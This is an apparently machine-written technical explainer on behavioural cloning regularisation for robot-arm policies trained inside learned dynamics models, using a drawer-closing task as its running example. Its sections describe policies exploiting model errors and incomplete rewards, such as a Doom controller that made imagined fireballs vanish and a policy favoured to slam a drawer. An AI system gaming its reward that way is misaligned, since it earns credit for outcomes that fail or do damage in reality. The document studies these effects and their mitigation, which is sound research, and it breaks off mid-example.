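# Behavioural cloning regularisation as a safeguard for policies trained inside learned dynamics models

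## Training a robot policy in a learned model, and what demonstrations add

Behavioural cloning regularisation is a technique for training robot controllers with reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves through trial and error guided by rewards. It is used when this training happens inside a learned model of the world instead of on the robot itself. The technique adds a penalty to the training objective for departing from what a human expert would do. This guards against behaviour that scores well in the model but fails or does damage on the real robot.

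The running example is a robot arm that must push a drawer shut. *DiWA* (Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2025) studied this task with a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-jointed arm, both in the simulated tabletop benchmark CALVIN and on a real table with a cabinet.

### States, actions and returns

The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, such as the joint angles and the drawer's position. The robot rarely has access to all of it. In the drawer task it receives observations, which are images from a fixed camera and a camera on the wrist. An action is a list of seven numbers, three that shift the gripper, three that rotate it and one that opens or closes it. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns observations into an action or a probability distribution over actions.

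After each action comes a reward, a number that expresses how well things are going. The return adds up the rewards of a whole attempt, or episode:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Chandra and colleagues set it to 0.999, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 90% of its value. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

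The return includes only what the designer put into the reward. If the only reward is one point for closing the drawer, a gentle push and a slam earn the same point, and the discount slightly favours whichever finishes sooner.

### Practice inside a learned model

The direct way to find a good policy is to let the arm practise on a real drawer. Real attempts use up time, equipment and human supervision, according to the survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), and a failed attempt can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. A hand-built simulator, in which engineers write down the geometry and physics of the scene, removes the danger and allows unlimited resets. But contact between many objects is hard to simulate accurately, and a policy tuned to the simulator's friction may fail on the real drawer. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist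 Agents*, lists this "sim-to-real gap" among the practical obstacles to reinforcement learning for general-purpose robots.

A learned dynamics model, or world model, replaces the engineers' equations with a network trained on recordings. For the real table, Chandra and colleagues recorded four hours of "play", in which a person steered the arm with a virtual-reality controller and handled the drawer, the cabinet and a loose cube with no set task. Each recorded transition consists of an observation, the action that followed and the next observation. Training adjusts the model's parameters φ so that the recorded outcomes become as probable as possible. In Zhu's formulation,

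$$\max_\phi \sum \log p_\phi(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions so far, $a_t$ the current action and $o_{t+1}$ the next observation. After enough examples, the model should predict that a push against the drawer front moves the drawer inwards, and that a push past its edge does not. This holds only within the model's coverage, the region of states and actions that the recordings represent well.

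Chandra and colleagues' model does most of its work on a compressed description. It condenses the camera images, together with a running memory of earlier ones, into 2,048 numbers called a latent state, $z_t$. An imagined rollout starts from a real observation converted into such a state. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state, and the cycle repeats:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid z_t, a_t).$$

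The physical robot does not move during these rollouts. After each batch, the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm makes actions that led to better-than-expected returns more probable, while limiting how far one update can shift the policy. The updated policy then generates new rollouts in the same frozen model.

Every predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so errors build up along a rollout. *DexWAC* (2026), which applies the method to dexterous manipulation, keeps its rollouts short for this reason. Chandra and colleagues used longer rollouts. In CALVIN, they raised the success rate on closing the drawer from 59% to 92% with five million imagined steps and no further interaction with the environment. A comparable method that practised directly in the CALVIN environment needed about 346,000 steps to reach the same level on that task, and about 2.5 million across all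 eight tasks. The simulated play recordings cover roughly 500,000 steps in six hours. At that pace, 2.5 million steps would take 30 hours of continuous motion, excluding resets.

However, direct practice can eventually match or exceed the offline result, because it uses the true dynamics and the true reward. A policy trained in a learned model is subject to the model's errors, and optimising for higher return can teach it to rely on them, a failure known as model exploitation.

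### Rewards and success classifiers

Play recordings contain no rewards, so the designer has to supply them. A sparse reward is given only on completion, such as one point when the drawer is shut. A dense reward scores progress throughout the attempt, for instance by how much the drawer's opening narrowed at each step. Dense rewards give the learning algorithm more information, but they require a quantity to measure, and the latent state has no labelled entry for the width of the opening. In simulation, Chandra and colleagues could train a version of their model on the true positions of objects, decode those positions from the latent state and compute a reward from them, which often gave better policies. They could not do this on a real table with two cameras, because that setup does not provide the objects' true positions.

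Their main method therefore uses a success classifier, a small network that estimates from a latent state whether the task is complete. It trains on 50 expert demonstrations per task. The frames that show success are positive examples, and 15% of the remaining frames are negative ones. During an imagined rollout, the reward at each step is the classifier's estimated probability of success. On held-out frames of the drawer task, its recall was 0.99 and its precision 0.89, so it missed almost no closed drawers, but in about one in nine of the frames it marked as closed, the drawer was not closed. *World4RL* (2025) also trains a binary classifier on success labels, because manipulation tasks typically have sparse rewards.

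The policy keeps receiving a per-step reward of this kind for as long as the drawer stays shut. *Dream to Remember* (2026), which reuses Chandra and colleagues' classifier, ends a rollout once the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.90, so that the policy cannot continue collecting reward after the task is done.

Even a perfect classifier would judge only the imagined outcome. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared videos generated by world models with what the same actions produced in a reference simulator, and had people label the generated outcomes. The baseline models tended to show completed tasks where the grasp had failed in the simulator, most visibly for policies that rarely succeeded. The paper's own model cut the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, which still leaves considerable room for a policy to be rewarded for actions that would fail in the real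 world.

### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

A policy that starts from random actions would seldom close a drawer, in imagination or elsewhere, and would seldom earn a sparse reward. Demonstrations provide a better start. Behavioural cloning (BC) treats them as a supervised learning problem: given what the expert observed, predict what the expert did. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{exp}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

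where $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the demonstration data. The loss falls as the policy gives more probability to the expert's actions. For a policy that outputs an average action plus noise of fixed size, minimising it amounts to minimising the squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's. Chandra and colleagues cloned a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them into actions over 20 small steps, and they summed the loss over those steps.

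The loss measures agreement in the states that the expert visited. Suppose the cloned policy lets the gripper drift a centimetre to the left of any demonstrated path. Its next action is then a guess from unfamiliar images, which may carry it further off, until it is pushing against the cabinet frame. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic bound on the damage. Let the policy err with probability ε per step on the expert's states, let an episode last T steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then the total expected cost J satisfies

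$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where π\* is the expert. One factor of T comes from the T occasions for a first mistake, and the other from the steps that may go wrong after it. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, independent errors would add a cost of 0.1. Compounding errors can add 10.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. The extra cost then grows as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the task's cost if the expert takes over afterwards. For a misplaced gripper, u is small because a person can steer it back. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and DAgger loses its advantage over behavioural cloning. This is consistent with the finding in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) that no algorithm beats quadratic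 growth in the worst case. DAgger also requires running the imperfect policy on the robot.

The problem is worse for robots because their actions are continuous. The quadratic bound assumes that the policy usually matches the expert's action exactly, which is feasible when choosing among a few buttons but not when choosing seven real numbers. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that if a cloned policy is smooth and deterministic, its error in execution can exceed its error on expert data by a factor exponential in the length of the task, even in stable systems, where disturbances die out by themselves. Diffusion policies, action chunking (committing to several actions at a time) and more widely spread demonstrations all help. Chandra and colleagues cloned a diffusion policy that issued four actions at a time,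 but it still closed the drawer in only 59% of attempts.

The exponential result also depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner who knew them could in principle avoid the problem. Play data provide some of that knowledge, which gives a theoretical reason to expect that practice in a learned model can repair a cloned policy. The demonstrations still influence the policy during this practice, because the BC regularisation term keeps the new policy close to a frozen copy of the cloned policy, called the reference policy.

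### Measuring physical safety

Physically unsafe behaviour is motion that risks damage or injury through excessive force, collision, or speed beyond what the hardware or people nearby can tolerate. Gao and colleagues define safety as keeping risks within stated limits, and those limits differ between studies. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored 24 policies on simulated tabletop tasks (the LIBERO benchmark) and kitchen tasks (RoboCasa-365). *ForceLDM* (2026) tested contact-heavy tasks such as plugging in a USB connector. *RoboPRO* (2026) counted collisions in tidy and cluttered scenes, and *A Hierarchical Approach to Imitation Learning for Manipulation Tasks* (2026) had a robot cut shapes out of sheets with a chisel.

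| Quantity | What the tester records | Limit or use |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | Highest force at any contact | 200 N (Fan and colleagues); 25 N (*ForceLDM*) |
| Joint torque | Highest torque at any joint | 87 N·m, a rated limit of the Panda arm (Fan and colleagues) |
| Self-collision | Any contact of the arm with itself | None allowed (Fan and colleagues) |
| Other collisions | Contact with furniture or other objects | Reported as a rate (*RoboPRO*) |
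| Speed | Speed of the gripper | 1 m/s, as a diagnostic only (Fan and colleagues) |
| Safety stops | Aborts at joint limits or under unsafe force | Count against completion (*A Hierarchical Approach to Imitation Learning for Manipulation Tasks*) |

Fan and colleagues leave speed out of the safety score because their recordings lack the context needed to judge whether a speed is risky, such as how near a person stands. They took the 200 N threshold from a standard for robots that work beside people, and they describe it as a proxy for use in simulation, not a certified limit. The share of episodes counted as safe depends on this threshold. On LIBERO it averaged 61% at 100 N, 78% at 200 N and 87% at 500 N.

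Whether a study reports peak or average force also matters. Some papers give the mean contact force over an episode, a measure described in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026). In Fan and colleagues' data, force typically stayed above the limit for 50 to 200 milliseconds at a time, which would barely affect an average over a whole episode. *ContactRL* (2025) calculated both the mean and the maximum from a real arm's wrist sensor, sampled 250 times a second over 360 handovers in which the robot took an object from a person's hand.

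None of these quantities can be inferred from task success. The fifteen LIBERO policies that succeeded in more than 90% of episodes broke at least one safety limit in 18–28% of episodes, and on RoboCasa-365, 38–56% of each policy's successes were unsafe. *SafeStage* (2026) applied stricter requirements, which also cover the state in which the robot leaves the scene, and found about 70% of successes unsafe. The policies in *RoboPRO* had collision rates between 0.09 and 0.15 even in tidy scenes, so clutter does not explain all collisions. Some studies include safety in the definition of success. In *ForceLDM*, a trial succeeds only if the force stays under 25 N. This test is stricter, but the resulting success rate does not distinguish a robot that missed the socket from one that pressed too hard.

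Fan and colleagues score drawer tasks only on peak force, joint torque and self-collision. They switch off the rules against arm–furniture force and displaced objects because the arm has to touch the furniture. No policy in their tests exceeded the torque limit, so whether a drawer was closed safely depends largely on how hard the arm pushed. Chandra and colleagues scored their hardware trials by success rate, over 20 attempts per skill. They call their method safer in the sense that training involves no physical exploration, but the trained policy could still slam the drawer.

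## How optimisation inside a learned model leads to unsafe behaviour

A policy trained in a learned model can end up slamming the drawer for two reasons. The first is model error. The model predicts a good outcome for an action that turns out badly on the real table, and training makes that action more likely. The second is an incomplete reward. The model may predict the slam and its result correctly, but the reward depends only on whether the drawer is shut, so training does not favour a gentle push.

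*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise separates incorrect predictions from unsafe selection among predicted futures. A more accurate model would correct only the first problem. An engineer can often tell the two apart by running the policy on the robot. If the policy receives much less reward there than in the learned model, either the model or the classifier that scored the imagined states was wrong. If it receives the predicted reward but still bangs the cabinet, the reward function was incomplete.

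### Why training favours overestimated actions

Suppose there are 100 ways of pushing the drawer and each is truly worth 0.5, because each closes the drawer half the time. The model estimates these values with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimates are right on average, but training raises the probability of whichever action has the highest one. The expected value of the highest of n estimates is

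$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat v_i\big] = \mu + \sigma\, m_n,$$

where μ is the true value, σ the standard deviation of the errors, and $m_n$ the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 100, $m_n$ is about 2.5, so the best-looking push appears to be worth about 0.75. On the robot it is worth 0.5, like all the others.

This is the simplest form of model exploitation, and it doesn't require large errors or a bias towards optimism. A wider search makes it worse. With 10,000 candidates, the best-looking one appears to be worth about 0.89. The search can also miss real improvements. If one of the 100 pushes were truly worth 0.6, it would have the highest estimate only about 8% of the time.

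The model's errors are usually larger where there is little data. Suppose 90 of the pushes resemble recorded ones and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the other 10 are unlike anything in the recordings and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. An optimiser that picks the push with the highest estimate will then choose one of the 10 unfamiliar pushes about 98% of the time, with an average estimate of 0.96.

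In a real network, similar actions tend to have similar errors, which reduces the number of independent candidates. But the search is also far larger than in this example. Chandra and colleagues' policy took five million imagined steps in one frozen model. A frozen model makes the same systematic error whenever the policy returns to the same state and action, so more training in that model does not average the error out.

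### How errors grow along a rollout

How fast errors build up along a rollout depends on the dynamics. Let every prediction add an error of at most ε, and let the dynamics multiply any existing error by at most L per step. After H steps, the error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}).$$

With an error of ε = 1 mm per step and H = 50 steps, the total error stays below 10 mm if L is 0.9, because the dynamics damp disturbances. If L is 1, the total can reach 50 mm, and if L is 1.1, the bound exceeds a metre. Contact can briefly make L large, since a one-millimetre difference may determine whether the gripper meets the drawer front or slips past its edge.

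The overestimate from selecting actions also accumulates over a rollout. If the policy chooses among 100 equally good actions at each of ten steps, and the rollout's value is the sum of its rewards, an overestimate of 0.25 per step makes the rollout appear to be worth 7.5 when its true value is 5.

*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, by Liu, Peng and colleagues, shows a rollout in which predicted and true rewards start close together but end almost fivefold apart, at 0.34 predicted and 1.64 true. The "knowledge boundary" is the edge of the region where a model's predictions are reliable, which is close to what coverage means here.

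### Why demonstration data make a model optimistic

Training does not constrain the model's predictions for events that are missing from the recordings. People teleoperating a robot arm avoid ramming the cabinet, so few recordings show what happens when the arm hits it. If nearly every recorded approach ends with a closed drawer, a model can get a low training error by predicting a closed drawer almost regardless of the action. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue formally in *World Models Dream of Success* that when the data contain only one action per situation, a model can fit that action's outcome without learning how the outcomes of other actions would differ.

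They also measured the resulting optimism. They altered successful demonstrations, for instance by weakening the grip or overshooting the approach, and ran the altered actions in the LIBERO simulator to see which failed. A model fine-tuned on LIBERO's official data gave 80% of 484 confirmed failures a predicted value above 0.5. Its predicted values averaged only 0.003 higher for successful actions than for failed ones. In tests with a physical arm that moved a cup, a model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations produced success-like predictions for 27 of 30 failing sequences. After retraining on failures, it did so for a third of them.

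On LIBERO-10, another set of tasks in the benchmark, the same kind of model was pessimistic, however. It gave almost every sequence a value below 0.5, including the successful ones, and its values still did not distinguish success from failure.

Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the data more directly in *PlayWorld*. They trained one video model on six hours of human demonstrations and another on six hours of autonomous play, in which a vision-language model proposed tasks and the robot attempted them. They compared the models' predictions with more than 500 real clips, using a measure of perceptual difference (lower is better). On successful episodes the models were nearly equal, at 0.084 for demonstrations and 0.082 for play. The gap was wider on missed grasps (0.080 against 0.066) and collisions (0.086 against 0.074). The most common error of the models trained on human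 data was "hallucinated success". *ProWorld* (2026) describes the same error, in which the world model predicts a successful lift when the real grasp missed.

These studies measured optimism about whether a task succeeds. It is an inference that the same models also underestimate damage, but the reason for the optimism applies more strongly to violent motion, which is rarer in the data than a missed grasp. Autonomous play does little to fill this gap. Yin and colleagues limited each joint to prevent drastic motions during data collection, a normal precaution for a robot left running overnight. Their recordings therefore contain slips and collisions, but probably few hard impacts.

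### Exploitation in a game and on robots

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives a well-known early demonstration. It uses a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and used them to train a recurrent network to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside this model.

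In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the imagined monsters from shooting during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, certain movements made it vanish. No movement has this effect in the real game. The controller could also read the model's internal memory, which made such loopholes easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the model's "temperature", τ, which sets how much randomness it adds to its predictions. They trained a controller at each setting and compared how long it survived in the model with its average survival time over 100 attempts at the real game.

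| Temperature τ | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. Exploitation only partly explains the result at the lowest setting, τ = 0.10, because the imagined monsters never shot, whatever the player did, and any controller would have survived. More randomness brought the fireballs back and made loopholes less reliable, and the controller trained at τ = 1.15 did better in the real game than in its model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the experiment as an agent optimising against "the quirks of a neural network".

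Recent work on robots describes the same problem in video models. According to *WoVR* (2026), rollouts that look plausible but are physically wrong produce false success signals, which reward the policy for exploiting the model's systematic errors. *HaWMPO* (2026) gives the same diagnosis.

Yin and colleagues found that a policy can learn to exploit a learned model's errors during training. They cloned diffusion policies from five to ten demonstrations, froze them, and trained a small network to choose the random numbers that each policy turns into actions. The reward was the predicted progress at each step. Training in a dynamics model built from play data raised real success rates by up to 65%. In a model built from demonstrations, the gains were smaller, and training became unstable as the policy began to exploit failures that the model did not detect. Real success then fell.

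In several runs with the weaker models, the policy partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high reward in the learned model, yet it often still worked well on the robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that these errors did little harm on the robot because they concerned states that never arise in reality. With prolonged training, however, some policies kept improving in the model while their real success rate declined, most clearly when they kept returning to a narrow set of highly rewarded imagined states. Yin and colleagues recommend stopping training early on the basis of real trials, regularising towards the pretrained policy, or both. Chandra and colleagues' run without the BC term is relevant to the second recommendation.

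Yin and colleagues report these observations without separate figures. Their set-up probably limited the damage, because the cloned policy was frozen and training could only choose among actions it could already generate. A policy free to change all its parameters could move further from the demonstrations.

Exploitation does not always outweigh the benefits of training. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena 2.0*, trained policies in seven learned models with three kinds of reward and tested them in the simulator that the models imitate. On a bell-pressing task, success rose from 44% to between 48% and 75%, depending on the model and reward, compared with 87% for a policy trained in the simulator itself. On a bottle task, it rose from 55% to between 56% and 71%, compared with 79%. But these figures are the best results reached within the training budget, so they would not reveal a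 later decline like the one Yin and colleagues saw.

### A limit on how far the policy may move

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) uses a small constructed example to show that average error can be low even when an individual error is disastrous. SPI stands for safe policy improvement, a guarantee that a new policy is not substantially worse than the one it replaces.

The example has four regions of states. In region 1, one action leads towards region 2 and then to region 4, where every step earns a reward of 1. Another action, $a_2$, leads to region 3, where every action earns a negative reward. The policy that collects the data almost never chooses $a_2$, so region 3 rarely appears in the data. The model wrongly assigns a reward of 20 to a state in that region.

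Suppose the true reward there is −1 and one recorded step in 1,000 comes from this state. The error of 21 adds only 0.021 to the average reward error, so an engineer who checks that average would see little wrong. But the best policy in the model always chooses $a_2$. In the real environment, that policy goes straight to region 3 and does worse than the policy it replaced.

Delgrange and colleagues conclude that each update must keep the new policy close to the one that produced the data. They measure the distance by the largest factor by which any action's probability increases:

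$$D = \max_{s,a} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

In the example, if the old policy chose $a_2$ once in 1,000 times, D is 1,000. The theorem requires D to stay below 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor, and it also limits how far any probability may fall. Under these conditions, and if the learned dynamics do not amplify small differences between states too strongly, the returns in the real environment and in the model satisfy

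$$\big|G_{\text{real}} - G_{\text{model}}\big| \;\le\; \bar T \cdot \frac{L_R/\gamma + K L_P}{1/D - \gamma}.$$

Here $\bar T$ is the average episode length under the old policy. $L_R$ and $L_P$ are the model's average errors in reward and in next state on that policy's data, and K reflects how sharply value can change between neighbouring states. If no action becomes much more likely than before, the new policy cannot spend much time in states the old one rarely visited, so the average error on the old data remains informative. As D approaches 1/γ, the denominator approaches zero and the bound becomes useless. The real improvement is at least the imagined improvement minus a similar error term, by a second theorem.

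The condition is very strict for long tasks. It allows an action's probability to rise by up to 11% when γ = 0.9, but by only 0.1% with Chandra and colleagues' value of 0.999. PPO implementations commonly allow 10–20% per update.

PPO also measures each change from the previous policy, so ten updates of 20% can multiply a probability by about six. Delgrange and colleagues avoid this accumulation by collecting new real data after every update, which keeps the model's data matched to the current policy. A frozen model receives no new data, so what matters is the policy's total distance from the recorded behaviour. This supports holding the policy to a fixed reference, but at γ = 0.999 the theorem guarantees almost nothing about a policy that has changed enough to be useful.

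Most of the experimental support also comes from a different setting. The main algorithm matched or exceeded PPO on 57 Atari games, but it learned from real game steps. A variant that trained its policy on imagined trajectories made progress in several games but had a lower median score than the baselines.

### Truncated rollouts as a rival explanation

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers have blamed model errors for failures that mostly come from cutting rollouts short. Their argument concerns methods that learn a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return still to come after taking action a in state s. After each imagined step from s to s′ with reward r, training applies the update

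$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big).$$

The estimate for one state thus relies on the estimate for the next, which is called bootstrapping. To limit compounding errors, these methods start rollouts from recorded states and stop after a few steps, often one or five. Some states can then be reached only on the last step. Training uses the value of such an "edge-of-reach" state to update the values of other states, but never corrects it. The policy shifts towards actions that lead to the most overestimated of these states, and the overestimates spread backwards to other states. As in the drawer example, optimisation selects for errors, but here the errors are in the value function instead of the model.

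Sims and colleagues tested whether model error was the whole problem by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. If it were, performance should have improved. Instead, on three datasets for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, normalised scores fell from between 88 and 115 to below 8. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, they fell from 107 to 17, from 104 to 72 and from 113 to 6. On Halfcheetah, scores barely changed on two datasets and fell 22% on the third.

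Two other results support their explanation. Value estimates in the learned models grew past 10¹⁰, which would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step, but the actual rewards in the model were below 10 and no higher than the true ones. In a simple two-dimensional environment, supplying correct values for edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states encountered, was enough to restore learning.

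The evidence shows that truncation alone can ruin training, but it does not show that model errors are harmless. The existing methods subtract a penalty where the model is uncertain. That penalty falls to zero with the true dynamics, so switching to them also removed a safeguard that had been holding down the value estimates. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the models for these benchmarks are highly accurate, which leaves little error for the policy to exploit. On tasks with image input, they got better results by keeping an uncertainty penalty alongside their own correction.

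The edge-of-reach argument cannot explain the Doom result either. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their controller with an evolutionary algorithm that scored it on total survival time, so there was no value function and no bootstrapping. The score of 2,086 was reward the controller collected in the model, not an estimate of future reward. Jin and colleagues also updated their policies without a value function, by comparing rollouts within a group. Truncated bootstrapping therefore cannot explain why those policies fell short of the ones trained in the simulator, though differences between the rewards may be part of the reason. Yin and colleagues did use a value function, which could have caused some of the decline they saw. But actions that earn high reward in imagination and make no sense in reality are direct evidence of model error.

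Longer rollouts reduce the edge-of-reach problem and increase exposure to model error. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, explain the trade-off by writing the training target for a rollout of H steps as

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j \hat r_{t+j+1} \;+\; \gamma^H Q(\hat s_{t+H}, \hat a_{t+H}).$$

The estimated return of a rollout adds the rewards predicted by the model to the value function's estimate at the end. With γ = 0.99, that final estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and less than 0.01 after 512. Ni and colleagues removed the usual penalties for unfamiliar actions and found that short rollouts then failed because of severe overestimation. Rollouts of 64 to 512 steps worked, provided that they stopped when the model became too uncertain. Across 33 datasets, the method was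 competitive with the leading cautious algorithms and set new best results on seven.

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same dilemma over rollout length. Both mechanisms occur, and which one matters more depends on the accuracy of the model, the length of the rollouts and whether the algorithm bootstraps. Model error is likely to matter more for robots handling objects in front of cameras, where contact is hard to predict, than it did in Sims and colleagues' locomotion benchmarks.

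### When the model is right and the reward is incomplete

If the reward doesn't depend on force, a policy can learn to slam the drawer even with a perfect model and a perfect value function. Chandra and colleagues' reward encourages slamming because it gives up to one point for every step the drawer stays shut. In a 100-step rollout, a policy that closes the drawer at step 20 collects about 80 points, while one that closes it at step 40 collects about 60. Training therefore favours closing the drawer as fast as the robot's controller allows. Ending the rollout at success, as *Dream to Remember* does, removes most of this bonus for speed. With a single reward for completion and γ = 0.999, closing the drawer 20 steps sooner raises the discounted reward by only about 2%.

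The obvious correction is to subtract a penalty for force from the reward, but the model must then predict force. Jin and colleagues note that cameras alone do not reliably reveal contact, force or slip. In their trials on a real robot, adding touch sensors raised the success rate for grasping a potato chip from 15% to 45%, which suggests that the camera images lacked information the task required. A camera-based model may therefore predict every frame correctly and still give no usable estimate of how hard the arm hit the drawer. Wang and colleagues distinguish task sufficiency from safety sufficiency, because a state description can contain everything needed to predict reward and still omit what distinguishes a safe action from a dangerous one. Speed is easier to penalise because the gripper's commanded movements are part of the action.

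Liu and colleagues' driving experiments show that better use of a learned model does not necessarily reduce harm. Their method discards imagined rollouts in which the model's uncertainty stays high, and rewards exploration where uncertainty is high. In a simulated highway scenario, its average reward was 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, the algorithm it builds on. Crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449. The car drove further, 502 metres instead of 391, so crash intensity per metre barely changed.

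## How the regularisation term works

BC regularisation changes what training maximises. Instead of predicted return alone, the objective becomes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,p_\phi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat r_t\Big]-\alpha\, D(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the return the learned model predicts. D is a distance between the policy and demonstrated behaviour, usually represented by the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and α is the regularisation weight. Setting α to zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning inside a learned model, while a very large α makes the best policy close to the cloned one.

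A suitable α depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the return but leaves the distance unchanged, so α must double to keep the same balance. A value of α from one study therefore means little in another whose rewards have a different scale.

### Origins in model-free reinforcement learning

The regularisation term comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings. Many offline methods are model-free, meaning they estimate the value function Q(s, a) directly from the recordings, without predicting future states. The estimates are unreliable for actions missing from the data, and a policy trained to maximise Q learns to choose those whose values are overestimated, much as it does inside a learned model.

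Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, brought several earlier remedies into one framework, called BRAC. Its objective is the return minus α times a distance from the behaviour policy, which is whatever policy collected the data. The penalty can go in two places. A "value penalty" subtracts it at every step of the return:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t-\alpha\, D(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\pi_b(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

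If the value function includes the penalty, an action is also penalised for any later departures from the data that it makes necessary. "Policy regularisation" leaves the value function unchanged and subtracts the penalty only when the policy is updated, so only the departure in the current state counts.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the behaviour policy was a half-trained controller with added noise. Staying close to it was meant to keep the value estimates reliable, not to reproduce expert skill or ensure physical safety. Performance depended heavily on the strength of the penalty, which Wu and colleagues chose by testing the trained policies in the simulated target environment. An engineer who wants to avoid running untested policies on a robot can't choose it this way.

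Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the idea to one extra term in an existing algorithm, TD3. Their version, TD3+BC, chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\big].$$

The second term is the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one. Fujimoto and Gu set λ to 2.5 divided by the average absolute value of Q, so that the balance between the two terms doesn't depend on reward scale. They call the 2.5 α. It scales the value term, so a larger α means weaker regularisation. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) multiplies the BC term by α instead, as the general objective above does.

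Across 15 datasets from simulated locomotion tasks, TD3+BC averaged about 65 on a normalised scale, compared with 40 for behavioural cloning alone. Reward weights of 2 and 3 worked equally well, but results on some tasks worsened at 1, which favours imitation, and at 4, which favours reward. Fujimoto and Gu also found that policies trained offline, including those trained with TD3+BC, varied greatly from one episode to the next. A policy with a good average score can therefore still perform very badly in some episodes, which matters more on a robot than in a benchmark.

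*BRAC+* (2021) shows mathematically that, under mild assumptions, learned values can diverge even when the policy update is regularised.

### One training update

Inside a learned model, a common choice of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right].$$

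It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as the trained policy chooses actions that the reference policy would rarely choose. With this distance, a typical update has three steps:

1. The policy and the frozen model generate imagined rollouts from recorded observations, and a reward model or success classifier scores them. DreamerV2, the algorithm in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), runs 2,500 such rollouts in parallel on one graphics processor, because it does not have to generate images along the way.
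2. The frozen reference policy computes how probable it would have made each sampled action. The log of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, multiplied by α, is the penalty for that action.
3. The algorithm makes actions more probable if their value minus the penalty is above average, and less probable if it is below.

Suppose the gripper is in front of the open drawer and has three options. The reference policy chooses a gentle push with probability 0.90, a firm push with probability 0.099 and a slam with probability 0.001. The learned model predicts values of 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 for them, in the same order.

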